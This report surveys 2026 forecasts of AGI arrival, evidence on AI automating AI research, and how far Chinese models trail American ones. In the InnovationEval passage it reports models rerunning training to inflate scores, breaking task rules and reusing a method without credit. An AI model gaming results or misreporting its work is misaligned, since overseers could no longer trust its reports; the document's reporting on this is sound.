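The first version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length the forecasters associated with the Automated Coder. In August 2026 the group added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It gave most weight to uplift because the level needed for the Automated Coder is easier to guess, since an engineer who works 20 times as fast with AI is doing very little of the work.

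A simplified version of the uplift method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that 0 means no benefit from AI, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a target uplift of 20. The result must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates imply that the Automated Coder will arrive in May 2028.

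With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the forecast date is November 2027. If engineers were working only 1.2 times as fast in August, that multiple minus one must rise from 0.2 to 19, and the date becomes May 2029. A speedup of 1.2 times was at the top of the range METR found in one study, although METR thought its results were too low because enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, but they probably exaggerate. The forecast therefore depends on a speedup that people cannot yet measure well.

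The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research, so models improve faster and can then do still more of it. The model also includes the growth of companies' compute and human workforces, and the time companies need to train new models. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. They would be too early if governments or companies deliberately slowed it down, for instance by adopting Amodei's proposed speed limit.

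#### Later, earlier, and earlier again

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Eli Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. In April, its forecasters moved their medians for that milestone earlier by about a year and a half, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

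The April update shows how much the forecast depends on its inputs. It shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his target from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. His new date was earlier than the May 2029 date in the table above mainly because, in the model, automation speeds up progress.

The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the dates only slightly. A commenter noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged even though Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away. One author replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

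In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shifted their forecasts much further toward earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although in August even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR compared the rate of progress on the ECI with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times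 as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

They then used several methods to estimate a new date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating from the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks pointed to late 2027. Among the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median was February 2027.

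The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's information about itself. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, AI's share would be only about 1.2, much closer to what the model had predicted. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The November forecast is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but the forecast could easily move later again.

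### What present models can and cannot do

AI is strongest in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it when it succeeds. By September 2026, models had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That month OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

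Success on automatic tests overstates how good AI is at software. Software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, for poor quality or for not following the project's conventions.

Models do much worse at tasks that require judgement. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models kept improving exponentially at some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

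Epoch AI found a similar gap in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is direct evidence against treating a high ECI score as a sign that AGI has arrived.

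AI models are also weak at visual perception and reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a Google team led by Kelly collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of the question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

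Small error rates add up over long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and a model does each correctly 97% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 54% of the time. Real agents can check their work and try again, so 54% is too low for jobs where mistakes are easy to spot. When mistakes are hard to spot, as in reading a medical scan, even a low error rate could prevent a company from using the model without supervision.

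How much these weaknesses delay AGI depends on how AGI arrives. If companies build it by automating one occupation after another, the weaknesses matter a lot, since many occupations need good eyesight and consistent work. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research first and then use the faster progress to fix whatever remains. AI research requires little visual perception but does require judgement about which ideas are worth trying, so METR's results on open-ended tasks are a more serious problem for that route. METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 well above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. It thought Mythos was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

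### Why the forecasts disagree

Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's because they define AGI differently, but definitions do not explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. AI as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is in most ways a higher standard than AI that beats the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will meet the higher standard before 2028, while the median expert on the panel gives about a 20% chance that it will meet the lower one by 2039. The panel's conditions on cost and on agreement among its members might add a few years to its forecast, but hardly decades.

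Part of the remaining gap may be due to timing. The institute's survey closed on 11 May, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts by more than a year between August and November, so seven months can matter a lot. But the panel's answers have tended to change slowly. In the spring, the panel again rated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, as it had in 2025. Over nine months, the experts' average answer rose by only 0.20 points, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89.

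Forecasters also disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress in 2025. But the article notes that someone could expect the same scores and a much later date for AGI because they think benchmarks tell us little about real work. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. For people with Mechanize's view, high mathematics scores are poor evidence that AGI is near, and results like Hong's are much better evidence.

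Respondents are not a random sample. People who join AI companies are more likely to believe that AI will soon be very powerful, which may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the American public. Employees also see unreleased models and internal results, so their optimism may be partly justified. Experts outside the companies have less information, but also less reason to believe the companies' plans will succeed.

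AI companies have a financial incentive to predict that AGI is near, because it helps them attract investors and staff. In Anthropic's case, it also strengthens the argument for restrictions on Chinese competitors. The AI Futures Project does not sell AI, but it wants governments to slow AI down, and an early date makes that more urgent. These incentives are a reason to check forecasters' records instead of relying on their reputations.

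### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of AI capabilities underestimated how fast they would improve, and the largest errors were in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

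Forecasters were even further off about research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in the panel, had expected AI to move faster than most people did, but gave only a 7% chance of this by December 2027.

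Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found the same pattern elsewhere:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
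| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025 found that some overestimated progress, but Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response.

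Leaders of AI companies have tended to predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only the one about a gold medal at the Olympiad came true. Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In a much older prediction that also failed, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

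The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average, and counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Amodei's forecast was closer than "miss" implies, since AI was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026. To correct for such delays, Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will usually take six to 18 months.

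The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, most thoroughly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By August the group put the figure at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also wrongly predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have brought the country's AI projects together and made compute a high priority, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

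Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of how useful AI is. The scenario's authors themselves estimated that AI was speeding up software research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates measure different things, but such a large reversal within a year suggests either a sharp acceleration or a serious error in one of them.

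Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, but its measured abilities have improved faster than forecast. This record is a good reason to expect automated research earlier than the panels do. It is a weaker reason to bring forward their date for AI that outperforms professionals in every occupation, since that also depends on judgement, reliability and cost.

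## Whether automated AI research would make a lead last

Even people who expect AI to take over AI research disagree about how that would affect the gap between the United States and China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, calls this the fundamental question in the debate over American controls. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, might give the front-runner a decisive lead, or its effects might be gradual. Anthropic and many hawks expect a decisive lead, while Jensen Huang and others who favor chip sales see self-improvement as another normal step in AI development.

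Rhodium Group treats AI self-improvement as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. Full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near. Whether a lead lasts depends on how much progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, and on how much of the gain a follower can copy.

### The feedback loop

Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software, which makes better AI. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Software efficiency doubles when developers can get the same performance with half the compute.

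Improvements also tend to get harder to find. Researchers describe the balance between these two effects with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far. In symbols:

- A = I^r, where A is software efficiency and I is cumulative research effort;
- once AI does all the research, the amount it does each month is proportional to A, if the number of chips stays the same.

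Suppose r is 2. Efficiency doubles when cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But twice as much AI labour is available to do it, so it takes only 71% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, later ones take this long:

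| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months |

When r is 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so the loop could produce only a temporary burst of progress.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from past software progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up AI progress considerably. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress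 more than ten.

These estimates of r rest on poor data, because researchers have only very imperfect measures of how much research went into a field and how much its software improved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It put much of the probability above 1, but its ranges extended below 1. A small error could change the conclusion, because progress accelerates if r is 1.2 and fades if it is 0.8.

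### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. The researchers thought compute for experiments would then probably hold progress back.

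Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this limit:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, 900 times as much labour would make progress about 42 times as fast, though the formula may not hold so far outside present experience. The same exponent, 0.55, also makes the feedback loop harder to sustain. If r describes a period when labour and compute grew together, and only labour grows now, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating.

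Forethought answers that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can test more ideas. If software progress multiplied effective compute as much as it multiplied labour, the threshold would return to 1. This effect is weaker for methods that developers can test only in very large models, because each generation of those models has tended to need more compute.

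The formula also shows why automation could make an advantage in chips more valuable. If two countries have equally good researchers and one has ten times the compute, that country makes progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. Once the researchers are AI models, they need chips too, so the same country also has ten times the labour and makes progress ten times as fast. This supports Anthropic's claim that compute will matter more as AI takes over research. The calculation assumes that the two countries' models are equally capable and that neither country learns from the other.

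### How a faster leader changes the gap

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a leader's score on a capability index rises 14 points a year, the recent trend on Epoch AI's index. A follower trails by seven months, or about 8 points. Automated research then triples the leader's pace for a year, and the leader gains 42 points.

| What the follower does | Its gain that year | Gap at the end | Time to reach the leader's year-end level |
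|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 14 points | about 36 points | 2.6 years |
| Copies everything seven months later | about 26 points | about 25 points | 7 months |

In the first case, the leader's lead grows from months to years. In the second, where the follower copies the leader, the leader's models become much better than the follower's at any given moment, but the follower still gains each ability seven months after the leader. If the leader's pace later returns to normal, the gap for the follower that copies shrinks back to 8 points, while the other follower stays 36 points behind.

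A government that tracks the lag might not see the first case coming. At the end of the year, the follower that kept its old pace has reached a score that the leader passed only about 10 months earlier. Measured by looking back, the lag is therefore about 10 months, although the follower needs 2.6 years to reach the leader's current level.

Real followers would probably fall between the two cases. They can automate some research themselves and learn from published methods or the leader's products. But a company that kept its best models for internal use would give rivals less to copy. AI companies already guard their methods for this reason. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

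The example measures only how far apart the models are. Even seven months could be decisive in war if Aschenbrenner is right.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

The feedback loop above assumes that AI can do all the work of research. Two groups tested that assumption in 2026 by giving AI agents whole research projects whose answers the agents could not look up.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Its designers chose a training method recently invented by people, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

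Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that and removing improvements that broke the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and transcripts show that both recognised what they were doing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such models as researchers would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

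Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still did not fully match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. But the test used a single invention, and human researchers do not invent something as good as SDPO every time they try. The test shows that these models could not reliably replace people on a project of this kind, but it does not measure how much they speed up people who work with them.

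Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and one about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

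The human graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, unconvincing experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half their budget for AI models. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these failures when it attempted one of the projects with OpenAI's own software.

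The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software bug. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents therefore did better at engineering than most of them expected, although they failed at research.

The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that AI had done the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", helped run the study, though they published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check. A larger uncertainty is how much progress at the frontier comes from open-ended research, which nobody outside the companies knows. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of that progress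 might come from raising well-defined scores, which AI already does well.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that most AI progress comes from researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart.

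Its strongest results are on tasks with a clear score. In one, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training has not sped up nearly this much, because the test's starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

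In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

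Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

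The company's productivity figures are harder to interpret. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has shown that AI could have made coding vastly faster while the extra code adds little to research, or only somewhat faster while the extra code is very useful. METR (2026) found in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence about productivity, partly because few people answered and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

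Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of software progress if compute stays the same. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, AI alone would roughly double that speed. If the true gain is twofold, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research "intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

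These numbers measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they discover. People stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI sorted the agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, and found that high-level planning was still a tiny share of the work. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so agents were not the only cause.

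Anthropic and OpenAI both expect the slowest parts of research to limit the overall speedup, a principle known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job goes about nine times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important one. Full self-improvement would remove the human bottlenecks but not the need for compute.

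### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's November assessment is the best outside check on such reports, and it led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

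The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The faster pace may also have a cause other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method like this can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop.

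*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli objects that the compute a company uses for experiments matters too. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress, whereas labour alone would have to rise 3.5 times to do the same. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the speed-up is then less than half.

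This disagreement matters for export controls. If much of the speed-up comes from compute for experiments, a Chinese company with equally good AI researchers but far fewer chips could not match it, so chip controls would help a lead last. The controls would be less effective if most of the speed-up came from better AI labour, although that labour also needs chips to run.

Some observers think rapid self-improvement has nearly begun. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it, and notes that simply extending a compounding speed-up would produce superintelligence within a year. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's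 Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. By contrast, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site.

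A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because the pace can double once when companies adopt a useful tool and then stay at the new level. To distinguish this from a feedback loop, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising while compute stayed about the same. Nobody has been able to observe that because AI companies are adding chips so quickly.

Faster research has not yet given any company a lasting lead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are about level on Epoch AI's index, though Anthropic should be pulling away if self-improvement already produced lasting leads. This is weaker evidence about China, because OpenAI also automates its research and has enough chips to make use of it, while a Chinese developer with far fewer chips would have to rely more on copying.

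## How far Chinese developers trail and how they catch up

Most estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. This lag limits how long American companies could slow down before Chinese ones overtook them. The lag also depends on how much Chinese developers can copy, and therefore on whether the United States can stop them.

### How researchers measure the lag

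The usual way to measure the lag is to place models on a common scale and compare release dates. If a Chinese model scores 145 in November and an American model first reached 145 in April, the lag is seven months. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, the ECI. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

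Governments also run tests of their own. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) chose the set in advance and included two tests that are not public, so that developers could not train on the questions. It then estimated each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of successes and failures, using the formula

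P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest in score to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, then about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

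Some estimates are the judgement of well-placed people. David Sacks said in June that the American lead was six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave the same figure in July as "kind of an average" (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Such people may know about unreleased models, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning. Sacks has defended chip sales to China and Anthropic opposes them, so their agreement makes the figure slightly more credible, unless both were repeating the same public estimates.

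### Why the estimates differ

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated its lag in several ways:

| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
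| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The first four rows show how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. The last row is a forecast of how long after Mythos Preview's release in April a Chinese model will match it. The forecast lag is longer because Mythos Preview was far more capable than Kimi K3.

The two indexes disagree because they measure different skills. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of coding problems and tasks for AI agents, at which Chinese models do well. The ECI also includes hard mathematics problems. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

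Developers' own figures make the gap look even smaller. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or agents and none cybersecurity. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. DeepSeek's V4 looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight on CAISI's. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

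A model can do better on public tests than on private ones because its developer trained it on similar problems. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, since good scores raise its share price. But many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. He considers Z.ai's scores genuine, though he expects its models to be good at a narrower range of tasks than American ones.

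The lag also varies by skill. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The American lead therefore looks much larger to an official worried about cyberattacks than to a company choosing a coding assistant.

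A percentage gap in scores is a poor measure of how many months one developer trails another. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and many people took this as near parity. But if both models are close to the maximum score on a test, a 2.7% difference can represent many months of progress.

Release dates can mislead too, because American companies often use a model internally for months before they sell it. Anthropic's staff got a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, while the public got Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, in June. When a Chinese model matches Fable 5, its lag will be about three and a half months shorter if measured from the public release instead of from February. Lambert guesses that Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them. When Sacks said in June that Z.ai's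 GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available" American models, the US government was still restricting Anthropic's strongest ones, as The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up* noted.

### The lag since DeepSeek R1

The table below uses Epoch AI's scores to track the lag from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. For each Chinese model, the longer figure counts from the last American record it beat, and the shorter one from the first it failed to beat. The figures for Kimi K3 come from scaling01 and use a preliminary score.

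| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American models just below and above | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139 | o1-mini, o1 | 1–4 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3–4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | about 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 156 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4–5 months |

Chinese models made almost no progress on the index between July and November 2025, so the lag grew by about a month every month. It shrank again when much better Chinese models arrived. An estimate of the lag made just after a big Chinese release will therefore be lower than one made just before it, even if the underlying competition has not changed.

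Other measurements of the gap moved in different directions in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported the UK institute's finding that open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the general lag of open-weight models had grown from three months to four. The gap shows no sign of closing steadily enough to predict when China will catch up.

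The American lead may now be growing. The ECI record rose to 174 in November, while Kimi K3 scores 158 on a recent version of the index. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, which may have closed some of that gap.

Reports in late November also described trouble at Chinese companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model about four times the size of GLM-5.4, that month but may not manage it until 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot loses all the computing power it rents abroad, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they could no longer distil American models at all, according to The News International's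 *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

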